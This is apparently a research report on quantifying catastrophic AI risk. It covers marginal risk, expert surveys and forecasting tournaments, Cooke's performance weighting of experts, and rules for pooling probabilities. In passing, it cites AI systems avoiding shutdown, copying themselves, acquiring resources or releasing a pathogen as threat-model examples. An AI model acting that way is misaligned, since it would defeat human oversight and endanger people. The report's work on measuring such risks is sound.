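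That last argument works best when the individual risks are small. As they grow, marginal risk becomes more misleading, because the developers' marginal risks add up to a smaller share of the total. If three developers each independently have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3%, and removing one developer lowers it by about a third. If each has a 50% chance, the total is 87.5%, and removing one lowers it only to 75%. Each developer could then truthfully report a marginal risk of 12.5 percentage points, but the three figures add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the total.

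The case for marginal risk is strongest when a company is choosing how to spend limited effort on safety, because it can only change the consequences of its own actions. Krueger's objections are stronger when the question is whether the resulting risk is acceptable. A fixed baseline would ensure that small increases are added together, so ten increases of 0.12 percentage points would count as 1.2 points however many companies shared them. But a company could still decide that 1.5% is tolerable because its competitors would go ahead anyway. Anthropic promises to say when it considers its models' absolute risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. But it commits to delaying a model for that reason only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

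## How far apart are experts on AI harm, and why?

Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm from AI often differ by a factor of ten, and in some studies by a factor of more than a hundred. In the largest surveys, experts give a single direct judgement of the whole risk, so multiplying many uncertain steps can't explain the disagreement.

### Measuring the spread

The standard deviation is a poor measure of disagreement about small probabilities. Here are two invented panels of five experts:

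| | Answers | Standard deviation | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.9 points | 0.01% to 1% |
| Panel B | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% | 4.0 points | 0.1% to 0.1% |

Four members of Panel B gave the same answer, while any two answers in Panel A differ by at least a factor of ten. The panels' standard deviations are almost equal because both depend mainly on the one answer of 10%.

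Quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, show the difference clearly. Analysts can express the gap between them in orders of magnitude:

log₁₀(upper quartile / lower quartile)

This gives 2 for Panel A, 0 for Panel B, and 2.3 for the Forecasting Research Institute's later outbreak survey, whose quartiles were 0.005% and 1%.

As with uplift, a ratio can't be calculated when the lower figure is 0%, and it doesn't show how much harm is at stake, so the gap in percentage points is also worth reporting.

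### AI researchers on extinction

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

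The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, but one standard deviation below the mean is −7%, which is impossible, so the percentiles are more informative. At least one researcher in 20 answered 0%, and at least one in 20 answered 70% or more. Some of the zeros may mean "impossible" and others "too small to bother with", and modelers would have to treat these very differently. The question also had no deadline, so one researcher may have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years.

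### What 272 experts counted as a catastrophe

The MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a deadline of September 2030. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

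On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the average probabilities for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval for the mean) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
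| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The numbers are less startling given how broadly "catastrophic" is defined. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent implies that a life is worth $100,000. The experts estimated harm over five years, so losses of $20 billion a year could apparently qualify without any single disaster. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

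The 18 results don't mean that some catastrophe is almost certain. The chance of at least one would be 85% if each risk had an independent 10% chance, but the categories overlap, the researchers expect the outcomes to be correlated, and they didn't ask anyone for the combined probability.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated the panel's mean, not how closely the experts agreed. About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, so an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies that their answers had a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points. Many experts must therefore have been far from the mean of 21.5%. The researchers report that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. When all 272 experts named the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

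The panel for each risk was also much smaller than 272, ranging from 163 people for lack of transparency in AI systems to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through public self-nomination and professional networks, so their response rate is unknown.

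Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The paper's main text gives no figures for how much answers changed between rounds, so it doesn't show whether the experts persuaded one another. Small changes would be hard to interpret anyway, because the later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether argument could bring people's forecasts closer together. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, biology, nuclear war or existential risk in general. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and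 then joined mixed groups and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the institute offered money for persuading others.

A catastrophe in this tournament meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference |
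|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 points |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 points |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 points |

The gap between the groups' forecasts shrinks over time as a ratio but grows in percentage points. For 2030, the ratio is large, but both probabilities are low. By 2100, the ratio is much smaller, but the difference in percentage points would have a far larger effect on an estimate of expected deaths.

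In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that this was true even of the most active participants.

The biology forecasts suggest that people can roughly agree on the parts of a risk and still disagree enormously about the total, which is a concern for anyone building scenario models. Bridget Williams reports that the biology experts put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, against 0.012% for superforecasters, a factor of 84. Only seven biology experts answered that question, so a few different answers could have changed their median substantially. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory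 leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that some forecasters never connected their estimates for these routes to their estimate of the total, or that the experts were worried about routes the tournament's questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

### Different readings of the question

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from experts answering different questions. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, while MIT's panel gave 21.5%, about 60 times higher, for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was some 800 million deaths, while MIT's was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the two panels disagree.

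Experts can also interpret the same question differently. MIT's researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One respondent asked whether to count all the harm from a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The two readings could produce very different answers, since a biased medical formula may still be better for patients than no test at all.

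The answer format also affects estimates. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of that effect would exceed the gap between the two groups. MIT's format, dividing 100 points among five levels, may also raise estimates because probabilities below 1% are awkward to express in it.

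Discussion is good at removing this kind of disagreement. In SaferAI's cyber pilot, for example, it apparently corrected one expert's misunderstanding. But experts can disagree even when the scenario is clear. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts estimated how effective an AI's persuasion would be in several described situations and still disagreed substantially within each one.

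### Different evidence

Experts also start with different information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Some of the others may have known the idea without the name, but those who didn't know it could not have considered a central argument for expecting AI to become dangerous.

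Forecasters can derive different base rates from the same historical record. For natural pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, the tournament's teams usually put the historical rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. If those rates continued to 2100, the probability of such a pathogen by then would be between 7% and 32%. For biological weapons, forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks or also failed and suspected ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a rate of zero for most types of attack.

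A follow-up to the tournament suggests that pooling evidence and agreeing on which cases to count are not enough to close the gap between experts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts remained far apart. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

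### Different views of what a test shows

The two groups of cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's pilot saw the same puzzles but disagreed about what solving them would mean for a real attack. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for tests that would matter to both their sceptical group and their worried group. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take such a finding seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one.

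Yet the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would do little to narrow the gap between them. For a typical pair with one member from each group, the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Many of the other questions that mattered most to one group mattered less to the other. The worried group wanted to know about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and whether AI systems actually seek power.

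Experts can identify a useful test through discussion, but someone then has to run it. Testing is more promising for narrower questions. A trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory bears directly on one factor in a risk model, whereas no test available by 2030 bears as directly on what AI will do by 2100.

### Different background beliefs

The 22 participants agreed about more than their other forecasts suggest. Both the sceptics and the worried group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI (extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being) over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The groups differed mainly on timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping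 the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Those dates reflect general views about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. In the original tournament, people who forecast higher AI risk also tended to forecast higher biological and nuclear risk, so at least part of the disagreement isn't about AI.

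Bayes' rule shows why such beliefs are hard to shift. Under the rule, a person multiplies their odds of catastrophe by how much more likely the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both groups see the same evidence and agree that this factor is 10. Someone starting at 0.1% rises to 1%, while someone starting at 25% rises to 77%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. The factor would have to be 333 to bring the sceptic up to 25%.

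People may disagree about which way the evidence points. If an AI company warns that its new model is dangerous, those who trust the company will worry more, while others may see the warning as advertising. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of more than 3,000 online debates, argues that sincere and well-informed discussion can rationally widen a disagreement when how people judge the evidence depends on their background beliefs.

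That explains why groups stay apart, but not why hardly anyone in the tournament changed their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The same pattern would fit a sincere belief that the danger comes later, so the evidence for bias is at most suggestive.

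### Who is on the panel

Recruitment partly determines the result. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. MIT's panel consisted of people willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. The MIT study acknowledges that such people may be unusually concerned.

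Rosenberg and colleagues went further and chose people because they disagreed. That design was right for studying the causes of disagreement, but the gap they found, 25% against 0.1%, doesn't measure how divided the field is.

Discussion among participants cannot correct for the absence of experts who did not take part. Researchers can recruit from a defined population, pay enough that busy or uninterested people also take part, and report results separately for groups with different backgrounds. Reporting only the combined median hides the problem, because adding ten people from the more worried group would raise the median without any new evidence about the risk.

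### Agreement without accuracy

Even when discussion brings experts' estimates together, the estimates may be no more accurate. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%, and all settle on 1% after talking. The median is still 1%, and if the true figure is 5%, the one expert who was right has switched to a wrong answer.

The reasons for a change therefore matter more than its size. An expert who changes an estimate after learning that the question excluded accidents has corrected a mistake, whereas one who does so because everyone else gave a lower number has added no information. These cases can be hard to tell apart. Both groups in the 2023 study said that a change of mind among their own peers would strongly affect their forecasts. Following peers is reasonable if they have seen something new, but it also lets one person's error spread through a group. A panel's estimates can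 also converge without anyone changing their mind, if the people with unusual views drop out.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

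## Should experts count for more when they score well on test questions?

Experts who score well on test questions should probably count for more, if those questions resemble the ones researchers want answered. In 42 of 49 past expert panels, weights based on test scores beat equal weights on a measure that combines how well the experts' ranges fit the true answers with how narrow the ranges are. No AI risk study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such weights. Good test questions about AI misuse would be hard to write, and no practical number of them could show whether an expert judges very rare events well.

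### How the classical model scores an expert

The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s at Delft University of Technology. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis to check against data.

The data come from seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For example, a panel on foodborne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

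For each question, an expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value. The expert should believe there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. An expert is well calibrated if, across the questions, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers fall in the respective bins.

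The analyst measures the mismatch with a formula called relative entropy:

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the expected share for a bin and sᵢ is the share of true answers that landed in it. A bin with no true answers adds nothing to I. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates 2N × I. For a well-calibrated expert answering independent questions, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, stress that the p-value is used only to grade experts, not to formally reject them.

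An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score for each question and averages these scores. The score is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and a uniform distribution over a background range, which is slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value. If the background range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15, roughly twice as much.

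An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. With a cut-off, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory requires some cut-off but doesn't fix its value. Analysts often try each possible one, calculate how well the remaining experts' combined answer scores on the seed questions, and keep the best. The panel's final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

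### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The table shows where the true answers fell:

| | Below 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above 95% value | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

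For Expert 1, the calculation is

2 × 10 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89.

No other pattern of ten answers gives a higher calibration score, because matching the expected counts exactly would require half an answer in a bin. Expert 2's 90% ranges missed the true value six times, when they should have missed it about once.

If Expert 2's ranges were half as wide, giving an information score of 1.15 against Expert 1's 0.55, the weights would barely change. Expert 1's weight would be proportional to 0.83 × 0.55, or 0.46, and Expert 2's to 0.002 × 1.15, or 0.002. Expert 2 would get about 0.5% of the total, or nothing with a cut-off of 0.01. Within a panel, calibration scores routinely differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by only a small factor, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

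The scores are also sensitive to luck. If one more true answer had fallen below Expert 1's range, making the pattern 2, 4, 3, 1, the calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more of ten true answers fall outside their ranges about 7% of the time.

### The record of past panels

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. In 32 of them, performance weights got a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights. This is a weak test because the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results.

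For a fairer comparison, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. They averaged over every possible split, and a study with ten seed questions has 45 of them. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. When they also set the weights with smaller and larger shares of the seed questions, performance weights won in 23 of 33, which is still better than chance but weaker evidence.

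*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) added 16 newer studies and found the 42 wins out of 49. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which means their ranges fitted the true answers badly.

Even so, equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the questions held back for testing. Their average calibration score was 0.54, against 0.43 for performance weights, and a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. Performance weights did better overall because their ranges were narrower. Whether narrower ranges are an improvement depends on their use. They help a planner choosing between two sea walls, but a regulator worried about missing a catastrophe may accept wider ones.

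Performance weighting also has a modest advantage for single best estimates. In the same data, the equally weighted median's typical error was about 13% larger than the performance-weighted median's.

Cooke and colleagues then tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so each shuffled "expert" was a random mixture of real ones. If nobody had lasting skill, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck would have produced two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

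Their conclusion that this refutes equal weighting goes too far. Experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to show who is better, and equal weights could then predict just as well as weights based on test scores.

### The case for equal weights

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen looked at 14 studies in 2008 and found that they did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

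These critics held back one seed question at a time and tested the combined forecast on it. Cooke argues that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who were wrong about it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail and recalculates, the first expert fits the remaining data four times as well, so the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Colson and Cooke also found large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones.

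The coin example is convincing, and holding back a fifth of the questions is a better test. But Cooke invented the method, co-wrote both large reviews, and designed the score used to judge the results. A test would be more persuasive if it were run by people with no stake in the method and used a score that both sides had accepted beforehand.

Equal weights also prevent one person from deciding the result. In at least 12 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted answer was the best-scoring expert's answer. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting had its greatest advantage in these cases, where it ignored every other expert. That may be acceptable for estimating salmonella, but a regulator would struggle to defend an AI risk limit that rested on one person's opinion.

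### Ice sheets and sea level

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, a question that also concerns events nobody has observed. In 2018, 22 experts attended workshops in the United States and Britain. They answered 16 seed questions about their field, then estimated snowfall, melting and ice flow for Greenland and Antarctica up to 2300. An earlier study by the same group used seed questions about quantities such as the average gain or loss of ice from Iceland's main glaciers in 2009–2010.

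The experts' calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead, which kept eight, because they wanted both workshops represented. The combined score fell only from 0.491 to 0.480. With 5°C of warming, the eight experts' weighted median for sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

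The choice of weights can change the result greatly. In a trial run with nine experts, the mean estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 with 3°C of warming was 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights, which counted only two of the experts. Nobody can yet check which estimate is closer. On an early ice-sheet panel in Colson and Cooke's review, equal weights did slightly better on the questions held back for testing.

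The weights can be unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the 2018 weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, using the best-scoring cut-off each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, their weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. The version with eight experts was much steadier, and removing any one seed question or expert hardly affected its scores.

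An expert's misunderstanding also distorts the combined estimate more when that expert has a high weight. Four of the 22 experts had estimated all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that was already displacing water and so wouldn't raise sea level. One of them had a high weight, so the team had to correct that expert's figures with an ice-sheet model.

### What AI risk studies do instead

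Murray and colleagues weight their nine cybersecurity experts equally by giving each the same chance of being drawn in the simulation. The epidemic survey and Righetti's review report medians, and MIT's study reports averages. None of these results depends on how well the experts scored on test questions.

In the closest recent use, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models answering test questions. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and their advantage was clearer when some of the models were unreliable. This is evidence about combining language models rather than estimating AI risk.

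AI researchers do use past performance in a cruder way when they recruit superforecasters. Colson and Cooke note that selecting superforecasters effectively gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in the original forecasting project. But superforecasters earned their status mostly by forecasting current events. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

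The effort required is one likely reason for the lack of seed questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, and SaferAI's experts already had to provide about 200 numbers in each round. Another obstacle is that SaferAI's experts choose their own confidence levels, whereas Cooke's method needs a median and fixed percentiles. Analysts can rescale the experts' ranges to 90% confidence, but the scores would then depend partly on the rescaling formula.

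Weights could change the results of these studies a great deal. In SaferAI's pilot, the average answer for the hardest puzzle was 58%. It would have been 72% if only members of Group A had passed a calibration test, and 38% if only members of Group B had.

### What could AI experts be tested on?

Good seed questions come from the same field as the real ones, have a clear answer, and can't be looked up. Bamber and colleagues prefer measurements due in the near future, although unfamiliar combinations of existing data also work. For AI misuse, researchers could try questions like these:

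| Possible seed question | Skill it would test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a new set of hacking tasks will a particular AI system solve? | Judging AI capability | No criminals or defenders involved |
| How far will a new model get in a simulated attack on a company network? | Judging longer attacks | Simulated defences may be weak |
| What share of ransomware victims paid last quarter, in figures not yet published? | Understanding criminals and victims | Sources may disagree about the answer |
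| How many novices in a laboratory trial will complete each task with AI? | Judging practical help | Trials are slow and expensive |

Lorenz and Fritz have already given language models a question similar to the first one. They hid one AI system's results on a hacking benchmark and asked the models to estimate them from the other systems' results. Researchers could give human experts the same task, which would need no new data.

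The third kind of question is closer to what risk models most need, but it is harder to score because estimates of damage vary widely between sources, as Jackson and colleagues report. An expert could lose nearly all their weight for disagreeing with a figure that was wrong.

Experts who work at home for weeks, as SaferAI's did, could look up any published answers to the test questions. Bamber's team had its experts answer the questions during the workshops. An AI study could do the same, or ask only about results that don't exist yet.

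The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. If all ten were about AI progress, an expert who underestimates progress in general could be too low on every one, and the formula would count one mistaken belief as ten separate errors. It would also give too much credit to an expert who guessed the overall trend correctly but knew little else. Mixing questions about AI, attackers and defenders would reduce this problem.

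Researchers could weight experts separately for each subject, since someone who knows how AI models perform may know little about ransom negotiations. But SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors from one expert at a time, and separate weights would break the link between that person's estimates unless the analysts modelled that link another way.

### Does the skill carry over to unprecedented events?

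The cross-validation results show that skill carries over from some seed questions to others in the same study, but not whether it carries over to the questions the study was meant to answer, because the true answers to those are rarely available.

Performance weights may help less on questions about terrorism and crime. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) ranks the 49 panels by their best expert's calibration, and a panel on terrorism and another on political violence both come near the bottom. The advantage of performance weights depends mainly on having at least one well-calibrated expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score of performance weights was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.2 times where it was lower.

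Performance weights still scored higher on the terrorism panel, by a factor of 1.3. On a panel about how people respond to different doses of biological weapons agents, the factor was 2.0. Two panels are far too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that performance weights help less with predicting how many people will try to use an agent, which depends on human intentions, than with estimating how much of it makes people ill, which is a matter of biology.

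Some of the skills that seed questions test should carry over to risk estimates. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time is probably overconfident about unfamiliar quantities too. Weighting experts by their scores is therefore reasonable for factors such as the success rate of a break-in or the number of ransomware groups, for which experts already give ranges.

Weighting experts by their test scores suits the epidemic forecasts much less well, because each expert gives a single probability for an event that will probably not happen. If researchers asked about ten independent events, each with a true probability of 3%, there would be a 74% chance that none of them happened. An expert who had put each at 0.3% would then look excellent despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Reliably distinguishing 3% from 0.3% would take hundreds of questions. A good score on ordinary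 seed questions doesn't help much either, because it shows that about 10% of true values fall outside the expert's ranges, but not how far outside.

For AI misuse, the sensible first step is to ask experts seed questions and publish the results with both equal weights and weights based on the scores. Readers could then see whether the choice of weights matters and, if it does, which experts caused the difference. The scores would be useful even if analysts kept equal weights. For example, ten or more seed questions would have given SaferAI some evidence on whether its confident outliers were overconfident or better informed.

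## How much does the rule for combining estimates change the answer?

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities into one. The common rules usually give similar results when a panel's estimates all lie between about 10% and 90%, but for rare catastrophes, the results of two defensible rules can differ by a factor of six or more. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the rules statisticians had proposed by then. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, still found no single best rule, because the choice depends on what the combined figure is for and how much information the experts share.

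### The rules

The mean of n experts' probabilities is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if n is even.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p). The analyst multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = O / (1 + O).

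This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. When the probabilities are small, an answer ten times lower than the rest therefore lowers the result by about the same factor as an answer ten times higher would raise it.

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%. The analyst raises the pooled odds, O, to a power a greater than 1, and the new probability is Oᵃ / (1 + Oᵃ). With a power of 2, odds of 1 to 4 (20%) become 1 to 16 (about 6%).

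Quantile averaging is for experts who give ranges. The analyst averages their 5% values, then their medians, then their 95% values.

### Two panels of five

The first panel below contains the final answers to the fourth puzzle in SaferAI's cyber pilot. The second is an invented panel on the yearly chance of a large epidemic, with about as much disagreement as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its later outbreak survey.

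| | Cyber pilot | Epidemic panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60, 55, 60, 33, 33% | 0.005, 0.01, 0.3, 1, 3% |
| Mean | 48% | 0.86% |
| Median | 55% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 48% | 0.14% |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 47% | 0.005% |

In the cyber pilot, the five odds multiply to about 0.67. The fifth root of that is 0.92, which converts to a probability of 48% (0.92 / 1.92). The median is higher because three of the five answers came from the more worried group.

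On the epidemic panel, the mean is six times the geometric mean of odds. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the expected deaths per year would be about 860 with the mean, 300 with the median and 140 with the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing lowers the last figure to the one implied by the most sceptical expert's estimate.

The rules give such different results here because they are sensitive to different estimates. The 3% estimate accounts for 70% of the mean. If the lowest estimate were a hundred times lower, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.14% to 0.05%. The median would stay at 0.3% after that change, or if the highest estimate rose from 3% to 30%.

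### New evidence that everyone shares

Suppose two experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%. A laboratory trial then produces a result that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by ten, which gives about 1% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If the analyst instead averages the original estimates and then updates that average on the same evidence, the answer is 35%.

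The geometric mean of odds gives 9.5% whether the estimates are combined before or after updating on the news. Dietrich and List call this property external Bayesianity, and point out that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release news. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain extra conditions, only this kind of pooling has the property, though Dietrich and List find those conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

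Defenders of the mean reply that the evidence should also change how much the analyst trusts each expert, because the expert at 10% gave the trial result a higher probability in advance than the expert at 0.1% did. If the analyst adjusts the weights accordingly, from 50:50 to about 65:35, the mean is 35% whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating. This is a good reply for an analyst who is willing to keep adjusting the weights, but none of the AI studies does so.

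### Outcomes that analysts split or merge

The mean does better when a question has more than two possible outcomes, because the combined probabilities still add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The mean is 33.3% for every outcome, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, or about 97% in total, and the median gives 25% for each, or 75% in total.

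An analyst can rescale the three figures to make them add up, but then the answer for one outcome depends on whether the experts also answered questions about the others. With rare events, the effect can be large. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an epidemic at 1%. One gives 0.99% to a laboratory accident and 0.01% to an attack, and the other gives the reverse. If the analyst takes the geometric mean for each outcome (accident, attack, no epidemic) and rescales, each cause gets about 0.1%, for a total of 0.2%. Pooling the experts' totals directly would have given 1%.

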